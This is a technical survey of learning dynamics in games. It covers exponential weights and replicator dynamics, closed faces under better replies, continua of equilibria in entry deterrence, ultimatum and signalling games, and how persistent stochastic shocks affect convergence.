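The theorem can apply to players who see only their own payoff and explore at random with probability δ, because their payoff estimates are then at most a multiple of 1/δ. It does apply if δ shrinks like 1/n^d with d between 0 and 1/2. These players still choose each excluded strategy occasionally, with a probability that shrinks only as fast as δ.

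The speed at which the remaining probability of the excluded strategies vanishes depends on the penalty and on the sum τ of the step sizes so far. In the table, c stands for a positive constant that depends on the game and the rule:

| Rule | Bound in terms of τ | Constant steps | Steps of 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | exp(−cτ) | shrinks by a constant factor per round | 1/nᶜ |
| Tsallis-INF, with penalty −4 × the sum of √xᵢ | 1/(c + τ)² | 1/n² | 1/(ln n)² |
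| Quadratic penalty | zero once τ is large enough | zero after finitely many rounds | zero after finitely many rounds |

These bounds hold with probability as close to 1 as desired if the players start close enough to the face. They also cover the quadratic penalty, even though it is not steep.

In matching pennies with an added strategy C that pays −2, C earns at least 1 less than A whatever the opponent plays. Exponential weights with a constant step of 0.1 therefore lowers the odds of C against A by a factor of at least e^0.1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the odds are less than 0.005% of their initial value. With steps of 1/n, they would be about half a percent or less.

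Constant steps usually hinder convergence under noise, because each new observation keeps moving the state by the same amount. Here only the excluded strategies have to vanish, so the state may keep moving inside the face. Boone and Mertikopoulos also simulated four three-player games with two strategies per player, using exponential weights with realised payoffs for 10,000 rounds. In all four, play approached minimal closed faces.

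### A gap in the proof for discrete rounds

Cauvin and colleagues found a gap in the proof by Boone and Mertikopoulos. The proof counts play as close to a face only if every strategy inside the face scores far higher than every strategy outside it.

This works at a corner, but not on larger faces. In matching pennies with C, suppose that player 1 chooses A with probability 0.999998, and B and C with probability 0.000001 each. The state is extremely close to the face with A and B, but not by the proof's measure, because B and C have the same score. The proof therefore does not cover a full neighbourhood of starting points around the face, which stochastic asymptotic stability requires. It leaves out the states near the corners, where the excluded strategies also cause trouble if C's payoff is −1/2.

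Cauvin and colleagues close the gap in continuous time by using a different measure. For exponential weights, this measure is minus the logarithm of the excluded strategy's probability, so it is large exactly when that strategy is rare, whatever the probabilities of the others. The inequality above applies to the same quantity from round to round for exponential weights in discrete rounds, so their fix should carry over.

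### A guarantee from every starting point

Whether a face is closed determines what happens near it. For other starting points, Boone and Mertikopoulos give a weaker guarantee, which holds with probability 1 in every game under slightly stricter conditions on the noise. The limit set of the learning process is resilient, meaning that for every strategy a player might switch to, the set contains some state where switching would not raise that player's payoff.

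Resilience is a weaker condition than it seems. In an example that Boone and Mertikopoulos adapt from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, two players each earn 1 if both go left or both go right and 0 otherwise, and each can also throw away 1/3 for no benefit. The face on which both always throw away 1/3 is resilient, because no single deviation is profitable against every state on it. Going left without the waste is profitable if the other player goes left, but where both go right it earns 0 instead of 2/3. Any mixture of left and right earns at most 1/2 against one of the two directions, which is also less than 2/3. However, everybody on the face could gain 1/3 by stopping the waste, so the face is not closed under better replies and does not attract.

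### Every attractor contains a pure strategy

Attracting sets need not be faces, but they cannot lie entirely in the interior. Flokas and colleagues prove this for the deterministic, continuous-time versions of follow-the-regularised-leader. As with mixed equilibria, the reason is that the flow preserves volume in the space of score differences, which also rules out attracting loops in the interior.

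For steep penalties, Flokas and colleagues also show that every asymptotically stable set contains at least one combination of pure strategies. This follows from repeating the volume argument on smaller and smaller faces. An asymptotically stable set must touch some face of the boundary. Paths that start on this face stay on it, so the part of the set on the face attracts nearby states within the face. By the volume argument, this part must touch the boundary of the face, and so on until we reach a corner.

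### Harmonic games have no attracting proper face

In some games, no face except the whole strategy space attracts. Theorem 6 of Cauvin and colleagues establishes this for harmonic games, which include all two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies. A game is harmonic if there are positive weights for the players and a mixed strategy q for each of them, with positive probability on every pure strategy, such that

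the weighted sum over players of (payoff of current play − payoff of switching to q) = 0

at every state, where each player's payoff from switching is calculated with the others' play unchanged. In ordinary matching pennies, the weights are equal and q is the even mixture.

To prove the result, suppose a proper face, one that leaves out at least one strategy, were closed under better replies. Let every player use q restricted to the face, with the outside strategies removed and the other probabilities scaled up to add to 1. The strategies inside the face then earn, on average under q, what current play earns, so they contribute nothing to the sum. Every outside strategy earns strictly less than current play, and q gives it positive probability. The weighted sum is therefore positive, which contradicts the definition.

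Noisy learning in matching pennies therefore cannot settle on a single side or corner of the square, but it may visit any of the four corners.

### Attracting cycles in the graph of deviations

Boone and Mertikopoulos conclude that closure under better replies is the only robust prediction about where regularised learning ends up. For faces this is right, but the graph of profitable deviations can contain more precise predictions. An example is Jordan's three-player game, where players 1 and 2 each want to match the next player and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. Its graph contains the cycle

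AAA → AAB → ABB → BBB → BBA → BAA → AAA,

where the letters are the choices of players 1, 2 and 3. At each of these six corners exactly one player gains by switching, and the switch leads to the next corner. At the other two corners, ABA and BAB, all three players gain by switching. Because the cycle uses both strategies of every player, the only closed face is the whole strategy space, a cube.

Yet the replicator dynamics approach the cycle itself, which consists of six edges of the cube. Near the corners, each player's score difference rises or falls at a rate of almost 1. When one player switches, let b be the score lead that the next player must lose before switching, and let a be the remaining player's lead. After b units of time, the next player switches, the remaining player's lead has grown to a + b, and the first player has a lead of b. So the pair of leads (b, a) becomes (a + b,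 b).

This is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, so the leads grow at each switch by a factor that tends to 1.618. The state passes closer and closer to the corners, and each lap takes about 18 times as long as the one before. The cycle is asymptotically stable but, unlike a closed face, it contains no Nash equilibrium, because at every point on it some player would gain by switching.

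*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that this kind of calculation is valid in general. It studies periodic walks in the preference graph, whose arrows point to the combination that the switching player prefers. Under best-response dynamics, paths in the space of scores are made of straight pieces, so linear algebra determines whether a walk is stable. The replicator dynamics are nonlinear and much harder to analyse directly, but far from the centre their paths resemble these straight pieces. Theorem 3.1 shows that a periodic walk is stable under the replicator dynamics if and only if it is stable under best-response dynamics.

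Similar cycles occur when a population plays against itself. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) describes a cycle along the edges between three strategies that attracts every interior path except the one that stays at the mixed equilibrium. It also constructs games whose only Nash equilibrium uses strategies 1, 2 and 3, while best-reply dynamics eliminate exactly these strategies from almost all starting points.

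Noise should not destroy the cycle in Jordan's game if players use exponential weights and learn what each strategy would have earned. Their choices hardly vary near the corners, so most of the randomness occurs while a player is switching strategies. Each switch takes roughly the same time in every lap, but the leads in cumulative payoff that noise would have to reverse keep growing. A process that starts close enough to the cycle should therefore follow it forever with probability close to 1.

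## What happens when the resting points form a continuum?

Many games have whole lines or surfaces of resting points. They are common in games where players move in sequence, because a player's plan for an event has no effect on payoffs if the event never happens. The theorems on escape from isolated saddle points are of little use for such games. They require a repelling direction, but at many equilibria on a line the eigenvalue along the line is zero and all the others are negative. They also rule out only one point at a time. A process can have probability zero of ending at any given point of a line and still be certain to end somewhere on it, just as a normally distributed number has probability zero of taking any given value.

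### Entry deterrence

An entrant decides whether to enter a market or stay out. If it enters, the incumbent either accommodates or fights. Both players get 2 if the entrant stays out and 0 if the incumbent fights. If the incumbent accommodates, the entrant gets 3 and the incumbent gets 1.

Once the entrant is in, fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1. Entry followed by accommodation is therefore a strict equilibrium. It is also the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that every player's plan is a best reply even in situations that do not arise. But if the incumbent plans to fight with probability at least 1/3, the entrant gets at most 2 by entering and does at least as well by staying out. When the entrant stays out, the plan to fight does not lower the incumbent's payoff.

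Let x be the probability of staying out and y the probability of accommodating. The replicator equations are

x' = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y),
y' = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Both rates of change are zero on the whole side x = 1, where nobody enters. The points on this side with y ≤ 2/3 are Nash equilibria. At each point on the side, the eigenvalue along the side is 0 and the other is 3y − 2, so the side attracts nearby states where y < 2/3 and repels them where y > 2/3.

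The logarithms of x and of y²(1 − y) both change at rate (1 − x)(2 − 3y), so y²(1 − y)/x is constant along every path. Since y²(1 − y) is at most 4/27, reached at y = 2/3, a path leads to the line of equilibria exactly when it starts with y below 2/3 and

x ≥ (27/4) × y²(1 − y).

Integrating over the square shows that this region contains exactly one third of all starting points. For example, if x starts at 0.5, the state comes to rest on the line at y ≈ 0.504 when y starts at 0.3, but goes to entry and accommodation when y starts at 0.35.

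In the entry deterrence game that Cauvin and colleagues simulate, about half of the starting points lead to states that are not pure. The share depends on the payoffs, and it rises to 53% if the entrant loses 2 instead of breaking even when the incumbent fights.

The paths stop on the line because incumbents learn to accommodate only while somebody enters, and entry dies out before enough of them have learned. Each equilibrium with y below 2/3 is stable but not asymptotically stable, because the dynamics do not correct a small push along the line. A series of such pushes can carry y past 2/3. Entry then becomes the better choice, and the state moves to the strict equilibrium, which small pushes cannot undo. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the disturbances, however small they are.

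The players' random choices do not necessarily produce enough shocks to keep play from settling on the line. Suppose that both players use exponential weights with steps of 1/n and learn what each strategy would have earned. Near y = 0.4, staying out earns 0.8 more than entering, so the probability of entry falls roughly like 1/n^0.8. The incumbent's score for accommodating rises relative to the score for fighting only in rounds with entry, and then by 1/n. The expected gains add up like the sum of 1/n^1.8, which is finite. If play comes close to the line late enough, y therefore settles at a random value below 2/3 with positive probability, and the players converge to a mixed equilibrium. Cauvin and colleagues rule out this outcome for random shocks of constant strength, which disturb the incumbent's scores even if nobody enters.

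### Steady mistakes by both sides

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, study disturbances of another kind, a steady inflow of mistakes. In their model, a fraction of each population misreads the game and learns a strategy that suits some other game. One of their examples has exactly the payoffs above. If the mistaken players choose each option half the time, and their fractions are δ_E among entrants and δ_I among incumbents, the equations for small δ are approximately

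x' = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) + δ_E(1/2 − x),
y' = y(1 − y)(1 − x) + δ_I(1/2 − y).

Near the line, mistaken entrants keep a small amount of entry going, about δ_E/(2(2 − 3y)). This teaches incumbents to accommodate and pushes y upwards. The incumbents' own mistakes pull y back towards 1/2. The two forces balance if

δ_I/δ_E = y(1 − y)/((2 − 3y)(2y − 1)).

For y between 1/2 and 2/3, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If the ratio of the mistake rates is smaller than this, no resting point remains near the line and entry prevails. If it is larger, there are two resting points. At a ratio of 10, one is an attractor near y = 0.53 and the other is a saddle point near y = 0.64. Gale and colleagues emphasise that only the ratio matters, so the threat to fight can survive even if mistakes are extremely rare.

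The result depends on what the mistaken players do. If an accommodated entrant earned 5 instead of 3, entering would be better than staying out against incumbents who fight half the time, so the threat to fight would disappear at any ratio. It could survive only if mistaken incumbents fought more than half the time.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer offers as little as possible. In laboratory experiments, however, the most common offer is about half.

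Gale and colleagues calculate the replicator dynamics for a sum of 40 units. Proposers can offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and responders can set any of the same numbers as their minimum acceptable offer, which gives 80 equations. Each of the 40 numbers has an equilibrium in which proposers offer it and responders accept nothing less, but only the equilibrium at 1 is subgame-perfect. Every strategy starts with a share of 1/40, and players who make mistakes also choose all strategies equally often.

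Without mistakes, the most common offer ends up at 9. With mistakes, the long-run offer depends mainly on which side makes more of them:

| Proposers' mistake rate | Responders: 10% | Responders: 1% | Responders: 0.1% | Responders: 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

When the offer settles at 9, many responders would accept less, but enough would refuse that proposers do not gain by lowering it. Since hardly anybody makes a lower offer, responders who would refuse one lose almost nothing. Mistakes by responders keep adding people who would refuse, while mistakes by proposers produce the low offers that put those people at a disadvantage.

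Gale and colleagues argue that responders should make more mistakes than proposers, because people pay less attention when little is at stake. They test this with a mistake rate that falls as the gap between a player's best and worst strategies grows. In all 16 parameter combinations they tried, responders were two to four times as error-prone as proposers and the offer settled at 9.

Gale and colleagues also ran 1,600 calculations in which all proposers started with one offer and all responders with one minimum. The offer usually ended at the responders' starting minimum if that was below 10, and at 10 if it was between 10 and about 25. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, because other distributions of mistakes give other numbers. However, the results were almost the same when up to 95% of mistaken players used an even split. Responders who insist on 20 lose so much when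 offers are near 9 that learning removes them.

The shares can also seem settled long before they are. Gale and colleagues recorded the offer as soon as the proposers' shares stopped changing in the first five decimal places. It was 7 or 9 at every combination of mistake rates, including those where it later fell to 1. The state first approaches the continuum of equilibria and then drifts along it.

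A comparison with the best-shot game supports this account. In that game, two players contribute to a public good, and only the larger contribution counts. Gale and colleagues reduce it to two options per player. The first mover gets 0.4 by contributing a lot, 3.7 by leaving that to the second mover, and 0 if neither does. The second mover gets 0.4 by stepping in and 0 otherwise. The equilibria in which the first mover contributes require the second mover to step in with a probability of at most 0.4/3.7, or about 11%. By the same integration as before, only about 3% of starting points lead to them, compared with one third in the entry game. Mistakes that make second movers step in half the time push the state away from these equilibria. In experiments on the full game, play was consistent with subgame perfection.

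### Signalling games under the replicator dynamics

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how words could acquire meaning without prior agreement. A sender observes which of several states has occurred and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. In a perfect code, every state has its own signal and the receiver answers each signal with the right act. With as many signals as states, the perfect codes are the strict equilibria, and Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, confirms that they are the only asymptotically stable resting points.

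Huttegger studies a population whose members are senders half the time and receivers half the time. With two equally likely states and two signals, almost all starting points lead to a perfect code. If the two states are not equally likely, or there are three or more, a positive share of starting points leads to other equilibria.

To see why equal probabilities matter, suppose that state 1 occurs with probability 0.8 and that receivers always choose act 1. They succeed 80% of the time, whatever senders do. Receivers lose by paying attention to the signals as long as each signal comes more often from state 1 than from state 2. This holds if senders choose signals at random, and still holds if they change their behaviour a little. So there is a solid region of sender mixtures at which nothing moves and every other receiver strategy does strictly worse, and this region attracts a positive share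 of starting points. With equally likely states, both signals would have to be more common in state 1 than in state 2, which is impossible because their probabilities add up to 1 in each state.

With three states, even equal probabilities do not help. Consider this code:

- In state 1, senders use signal A or B, in any proportion.
- In states 2 and 3, they use signal C.
- Receivers answer A and B with act 1, and C with act 2 or 3, in any proportion.

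Communication succeeds two thirds of the time. It would always succeed if B stood for state 2, but senders and receivers would have to change together. A sender who uses B in state 2 gets the wrong act, and a receiver who answers B with act 2 fails whenever B is sent in state 1. The two proportions can vary independently, so the equilibria form a square. The equilibria inside the square are stable, and Huttegger shows that sets of this kind attract a positive share of starting points.

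Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, shows which imperfect codes are stable in this sense. A code can be stable even if several states share a signal or several signals share a state. It is not stable if two signals stand for the same two states, or if one signal is unused while receivers never choose the act for some state. For example, at the corner of the square where senders never use B and receivers never choose act 2, newcomers who use B for state 2 and respond to it with act 2 do no worse against the others and do better when they meet each other.

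Random drift can carry a population across the square to such a corner because selection does not oppose it. Huttegger concludes that only perfect codes withstand both selection and drift. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) likewise note that the importance of the imperfect equilibria depends on how they respond to perturbations such as mutation.

For two states and two signals, we can calculate this response in the same way as for the entry game. Let p be the probability of the more common state, and let mistaken players choose each of their four strategies equally often. Mistaken receivers sometimes pay attention to the signals, and this gives senders a slight incentive to be informative. Mistakes by senders make the signals random again. The state in which receivers ignore the signals and senders use both equally often remains stable if

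(receivers' mistake rate)/(senders' mistake rate) < 2(2p − 1)²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

If the two rates are equal, the uninformative state survives mutation only if p exceeds about 0.79. Mutation therefore eliminates it when the two states are about equally common, but not when one is much more common than the other.

### Learning a code with urns

In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues study two individuals who learn by the Erev–Roth rule. The sender has an urn for each of two equally likely states, with balls for signals A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for acts 1 and 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind, and after a success each player adds one ball of the kind just drawn.

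Let a and b be the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn for state 1, and c and d the numbers in the urn for state 2, each divided by the total number of balls in both urns. If Q = ad − bc is zero, the sender uses A equally often in both states, so the signals carry no information. The points where Q = 0 form a surface of resting points of the mean dynamic, and the players start exactly on it. Without noise they would stay there forever, so a theorem about almost all starting points does not establish what they do.

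Argiento and colleagues prove that the success rate nevertheless tends to 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two perfect codes emerges with probability 1/2. The mean motion always increases the absolute value of Q, so the surface is repelling. The standard theorems did not cover this case, because they concern isolated points or single orbits and assume step sizes fixed in advance, whereas here the step size depends on the number of successes so far. Argiento and colleagues therefore repeat the escape argument from the matching game, with Q replacing the sum of the scores.

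This argument fails at the edges of the surface, where one signal falls out of use or almost all successes occur in one state, because the noise vanishes there. To rule out the edges, Argiento and colleagues track the share of successes that occur in state 1, which on average moves towards 1/2. They compare it with the share in Pólya's urn, whose limit is strictly between 0 and 1 with probability 1, and conclude that the share of successes cannot tend to 0 or 1. By symmetry, neither signal falls out of use. When the two states are not equally likely, simulations suggest that the receiver may end up ignoring the signals.

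Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, prove less for larger games. With any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, the expected payoff never falls on average from one round to the next, so it converges with probability 1, and the process approaches the set of resting points. But a perfect code is no longer certain to emerge. If we draw a line between each state and every signal that stands for it, then every code in which each connected group contains only one state or only one signal emerges with positive probability, provided that no state or signal is left out. The long-run success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. The three-state code above meets this condition, so it can emerge, and because it has two groups, it succeeds two thirds of the time.

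Two players can get trapped in this way under the rule, even though a single player always returns to a neglected strategy. After n rounds of the three-state code, the sender draws B in state 2 with a probability of order 1/n, and the receiver answers B with act 2 with a probability of the same order. A success needs both in the same round, which has a probability of order 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with positive probability the players never again succeed in using B for state 2.

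Random drift can carry a population to a corner of the square, but chance does not carry the learners there. In state 1, A and B both succeed almost every time, so the sender's urn behaves like Pólya's urn, and the proportion of B settles at a random value strictly between 0 and 1. The proportions of acts 2 and 3 in the receiver's urn for C settle in the same way. Both signals for state 1 stay in use, and communication about states 2 and 3 continues to fail half the time.

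## What changes when the noise never dies down?

When step sizes shrink, the noise still to come shrinks too. Learning can then settle at a mixed equilibrium if the mean dynamic attracts nearby states to it, as it does for the hawk–dove learner who meets copies of itself. If the noise stays at constant strength, learning cannot converge to any mixed state, even one that is stable under the mean dynamic. Play may still spend most of its time near a mixed equilibrium, depending on the game, the strength of the noise and where the noise enters the learning process.

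### Why no mixture can be a limit

Take a player with two strategies, A and B. Let x again be the probability of A and U the score of A minus the score of B, so that U = ln(x/(1 − x)) under exponential weights. If random shocks hit the payoffs all the time, U follows a stochastic differential equation:

dU = g dt + σ dW.

Here g is the payoff gap between A and B, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. Over a short time h, U changes by gh plus a normally distributed random number with mean zero and variance σ²h. If the shocks to A and B are independent and have strengths σ_A and σ_B, then σ² = σ_A² + σ_B².

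Learning in rounds with a constant step size produces noise of this kind. With a step of 0.1, one unit of time takes ten rounds. If the observed payoff gap has variance 1 in each round, the noise adds 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 to the variance of U per unit of time. With a step of 1/n in round n, the added variance per unit of time is about 1/n, which shrinks toward zero.

If x converged to a value strictly between 0 and 1, U would converge to a finite number, so its change over each unit of time would tend to zero. The payoff gap's contribution to this change would tend to a constant, so the noise's contribution would have to as well. But the noise adds an independent normal number with variance σ² in every unit of time, and a sequence of such numbers does not converge. So x cannot converge to a mixture, however strongly the mean dynamic pulls it there.

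### Three random versions of the replicator equation

The replicator equation has three well-known random versions, which differ in what the shocks hit.

Fudenberg and Harris proposed in 1992 that shocks affect the growth of whole populations. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, give the example of squirrels that store either few or many nuts for the winter. Storing many helps in a long winter but exposes the squirrels to predators. The harshness of the winter affects all squirrels with the same strategy alike, so its effect does not average out even in a very large population. If N_A is the number of individuals who use A, then

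dN_A = N_A × (payoff of A × dt + σ_A dW_A).

In the imitation version, individuals copy others at a rate that rises with the others' current payoffs. The shocks then act directly on the shares:

dx = x(1 − x)(g dt + σ dW).

Mertikopoulos and Viossat derive this equation from imitation, while Cauvin and colleagues credit it to Foster and Young, who introduced a random replicator equation in 1990.

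In the third version, the equation for U above, the shocks affect a learner's scores. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010) derived the corresponding equation for the probabilities in *The Emergence of Rational Behavior in the Presence of Stochastic Perturbations*.

Without shocks, all three reduce to the ordinary replicator equation. To compare them with shocks, we can rewrite each as an equation for U using Itô's formula. Under this formula, a function of a randomly moving quantity has an extra drift equal to half the function's curvature times the quantity's variance per unit of time. The extra drift arises because equal jumps up and down in the quantity change a curved function by unequal amounts. For example, x = 0.1 when U = −ln 9. Raising U by 1 gives x = 0.232, and lowering it by 1 gives x = 0.039, so the average is 0.136 instead of 0.1.

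In the population version, the curvature of ln N_A is −1/N_A², so ln N_A drifts at a rate equal to the payoff of A minus σ_A²/2. Subtracting the same expression for B gives the drift of U. In the imitation version, the curvature of ln(x/(1 − x)) is −(1 − 2x)/(x²(1 − x)²), and x has variance x²(1 − x)²σ² per unit of time. The extra drift of U is therefore −(1 − 2x)σ²/2. The noise term is σ dW in every version, so only the drift differs:

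| Version | Drift of U | Drift of x, beyond the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy exponential weights | g | x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)σ²/2 |
| Shocks to populations | g − (σ_A² − σ_B²)/2 | x(1 − x)(σ_B²(1 − x) − σ_A²x) |
| Imitation | g − (1 − 2x)σ²/2 | none |

### Which corners attract

Consider the corner where everybody plays A, and let G be the gain from switching to B there. G is negative if the corner is a strict equilibrium. Play that starts near the corner converges to it with high probability if U drifts upwards there, because over time the drift outgrows the noise. Setting x = 1 and g = −G in the table gives the condition for each version. The last column applies the conditions to a case where A always earns 1 more than B but has stronger shocks (σ_A = 2 and σ_B = 1):

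| Version | The corner attracts if | Outcome if A always earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy exponential weights | G < 0 | A takes over with probability 1 |
| Shocks to populations | G < (σ_B² − σ_A²)/2 | B takes over with probability 1 |
| Imitation | G < (σ_A² + σ_B²)/2 | from an even start, A takes over with probability 0.76 and B with probability 0.24 |

Only noisy exponential weights preserves the property that the attracting points are exactly the strict equilibria. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas also show that it eliminates dominated strategies however strong the shocks are, because the accumulated payoff gap grows faster than the noise in the scores.

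Shocks to populations can make a strict equilibrium unstable and a corner that is not an equilibrium stable. Hofbauer and Imhof explain this in *Time Averages, Recurrence and Transience in the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2009) using a modified game, in which each strategy's payoff is reduced by half the variance of its shocks. The strict equilibria of this modified game attract nearby populations. Variance lowers long-run growth because growth compounds. A population that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next ends up at 75% of its original size, although its average growth rate is zero.

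Under imitation, every strict equilibrium attracts, but so do other corners if the shocks are strong. In the matching game, a player at a mismatch would gain 1 by switching. If the shocks to each strategy have a strength above 1, then (σ_A² + σ_B²)/2 exceeds this gain and all four corners attract, including the two mismatches. Mertikopoulos and Viossat explain this with two successive, opposite shocks. If a rare strategy's share rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends at 99% of its initial value. Such losses accumulate, and the rare strategy spreads only if its payoff advantage exceeds them.

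The contrast is clearest when both strategies always earn the same payoff. Under noisy exponential weights, each strategy's share then comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 again and again. When shocks hit populations, the strategy with the weaker shocks takes over with probability 1. Under imitation, one strategy takes over, and each strategy's chance of doing so equals its initial share.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that the unwanted stable corners disappear if individuals imitate strategies based on cumulative rather than current payoffs, because the noise then averages out before anyone acts on it.

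The population result also depends on how the modeller treats continuous noise. The equations above use Itô's convention, which multiplies each small shock by the population size just before it. The Stratonovich convention uses the size midway through the shock. Hofbauer and Imhof show that the original payoffs then replace the modified ones. As a result, ln N_A drifts at a rate equal to the payoff of A, and U follows the same equation as under noisy exponential weights.

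### Every player comes close to a pure strategy

Cauvin and colleagues study follow-the-regularised-leader rules with steep penalties, of which noisy exponential weights is the main example. They prove (Theorem 1) that, with probability 1, every player in every game comes within any given distance ε of some pure strategy in finite time. The shocks may be weak, but they have to reach all strategies and must not fade at the corners. Noise that comes only from random choices does not meet this condition.

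The proof for a player with m strategies follows the quantity

exp(λ) + m − 1 − (sum of exp(λxᵢ) over all strategies),

which is zero at the pure strategies and positive everywhere else. Because the exponential function curves upwards, noise in the probabilities raises the sum on average and so lowers the whole quantity. This effect grows like λ², while payoffs can raise the quantity only in proportion to λ. If λ is large enough, the quantity therefore falls at some minimum average rate as long as the player is not within ε of a pure strategy. It cannot become negative, so the average time until the player gets there is finite.

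The player may leave, but applying the theorem repeatedly shows that the player keeps coming arbitrarily close to pure strategies, though not always to the same one. If play converges, its limit must therefore be pure, and by Theorem 3 it must also be a Nash equilibrium. Near any other pure strategy profile, some player has a better strategy, and its lead in the scores eventually outgrows the noise. So play never converges in a game without a pure equilibrium.

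In the entry deterrence game, this still leaves the pure equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent always plans to fight. But the incumbent's score for accommodating has no downward trend relative to the score for fighting, so shocks keep lifting the probability of accommodating above 2/3. Sometimes it stays there long enough to make entry attractive, and with probability 1 play eventually settles at the strict equilibrium.

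### How a mixture can remain the centre of play

The average time in Theorem 1 can be enormous. Cauvin and colleagues bound it by a multiple of exp(λ)/λ. For exponential weights with two strategies, λ is of the order of

(1 + σ_max²)/(σ_min² × ε²),

where σ_max and σ_min are the greatest and smallest strengths of the shocks. If all shocks have strength 0.5 and ε is 0.01, λ is of the order of 50,000. The bound shows that the time is finite, but says little about how long it is.

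Theorem 1 also covers the hawk–dove learner who meets copies of itself, because the proof requires only that payoffs are bounded. If p is the probability of hawk, the payoff gap is 1 − 2p, so the mean motion always pulls p back to 1/2. With shocks of strength 0.5 to both strategies, p takes on average about 70 units of time to get from 1/2 to either 0.1 or 0.9, and about 380,000 units to reach 0.01 or 0.99. With shocks half as strong, reaching 0.01 or 0.99 takes about 10²² units. Every player comes close to a pure strategy in finite time, but an observer may see only play near the mixed equilibrium.

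In this game, the fraction of time that p spends in each region tends to a fixed value. If both shocks have strength s, the long-run density of p is proportional to

(p(1 − p))^(1/s² − 1).

| Strength of each shock | Shape of the long-run distribution | Standard deviation of p | Time with p below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | single peak at 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.5% |
| 1 | uniform | 0.29 | 20% |
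| 2 | peaks at 0 and 1 | 0.41 | 62% |

Fudenberg and Harris had already calculated this distribution for shocks to populations. If all shocks are equally strong, the correction is the same for every strategy and cancels, so their equation is the same as the one for noisy exponential weights. Under it, two individuals who meet at random use different strategies 1/(2 + s²) of the time in the long run, compared with 1/2 at the exact equilibrium.

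For imitation, the exponent in the density is 1/s² − 2, so the distribution is wider and exists only if s is below 1. With stronger shocks, the population ends up all hawks or all doves, even though neither state is an equilibrium.

How much the shocks matter in the long run depends on how fast players learn. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas let players multiply their scores by a learning rate, which scales payoffs and shocks alike. Halving the rate halves the payoff gap in the equation for U but cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, so the long-run distribution is the same as if the variance of the shocks had been halved. Play can therefore converge to 1/2 if the steps shrink towards zero, but not if they stay constant.

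The average of p over time tends to 1/2 at every strength in the table. U keeps returning to moderate values, so U(t)/t tends to zero. The noise divided by t also tends to zero, so the average over time of the payoff gap 1 − 2p must tend to zero too.

Hofbauer and Imhof prove a general averaging principle of this kind for shocks to populations, which they apply to the modified game. It holds if the process is positive recurrent, meaning that it returns to every neighbourhood of every interior state and takes a finite time to do so on average. Over time, the average shares then converge to the only interior equilibrium of the modified game. If the shocks to hawks have strength 1 and those to doves 0.5, the average share of hawks tends to

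1/2 − (1 − 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.31.

If the variance of the hawks' shocks exceeds that of the doves' shocks by more than 2, hawks disappear with probability 1. Under noisy exponential weights, the average stays at 1/2 even when the shocks are unequal.

Rock–paper–scissors shows how the long-run behaviour depends on the payoffs. Suppose that a winner earns b, a loser loses c and a tie pays nothing, and that a single population plays the game with equal shocks of strength σ. Hofbauer and Imhof distinguish three cases:

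- If b is greater than c, the even mixture attracts under the replicator dynamics. With shocks, the long-run density is proportional to the product of the three shares, raised to the power (b − c)/(3σ²) − 1. For b = 2 and c = 1, it is uniform on the triangle if σ² = 1/3, and it has a single peak at the even mixture if the shocks are weaker.
- If b is less than c, the even mixture repels and the shares converge to the boundary with probability 1, however weak the shocks are.
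- If b equals c, the process is not positive recurrent. Hofbauer and Imhof conjecture that it keeps returning to every neighbourhood but takes infinitely long to do so on average.

Imhof proved in 2005 that if a game has an evolutionarily stable strategy that uses all pure strategies, and the shocks are weak enough, the population spends most of its time near that strategy. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sandholm extended this kind of result in 2008 to permanent games, in which the replicator dynamics eventually keep all interior paths at least a fixed distance away from the boundary. With weak shocks, the long-run distribution in these games concentrates near the interior attractor, which may be a cycle instead of a point.

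These results are consistent with those of Cauvin and colleagues, because under constant noise play can return to a mixture again and again even though it cannot converge to it. These results also depend on an interior attractor, which a single population can have but which the volume argument rules out when players learn separately.

### Zero-sum games drift outwards

Matching pennies has no pull towards its mixed equilibrium when two players learn separately. Let the winner earn 1 and the loser 0, and consider again

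E = −½ ln(16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)),

which rises from the centre towards the edges and is constant along the paths of the replicator dynamics. If the players use noisy exponential weights and each player's score difference has variance σ² per unit of time, Itô's formula gives the average rate of change of E as

σ²(x(1 − x) + y(1 − y))/2.

This is positive everywhere in the interior, so noise drives play outwards on average. With steps of 1/n, these increases have a finite total, and play settles into circling one of the closed loops. With constant noise, the increases never stop. If all shocks have strength 0.5, players who start at the centre take between 4 and 7 units of time on average to reach the loop through (0.9, 0.5), which is less than the time of one lap round the centre.

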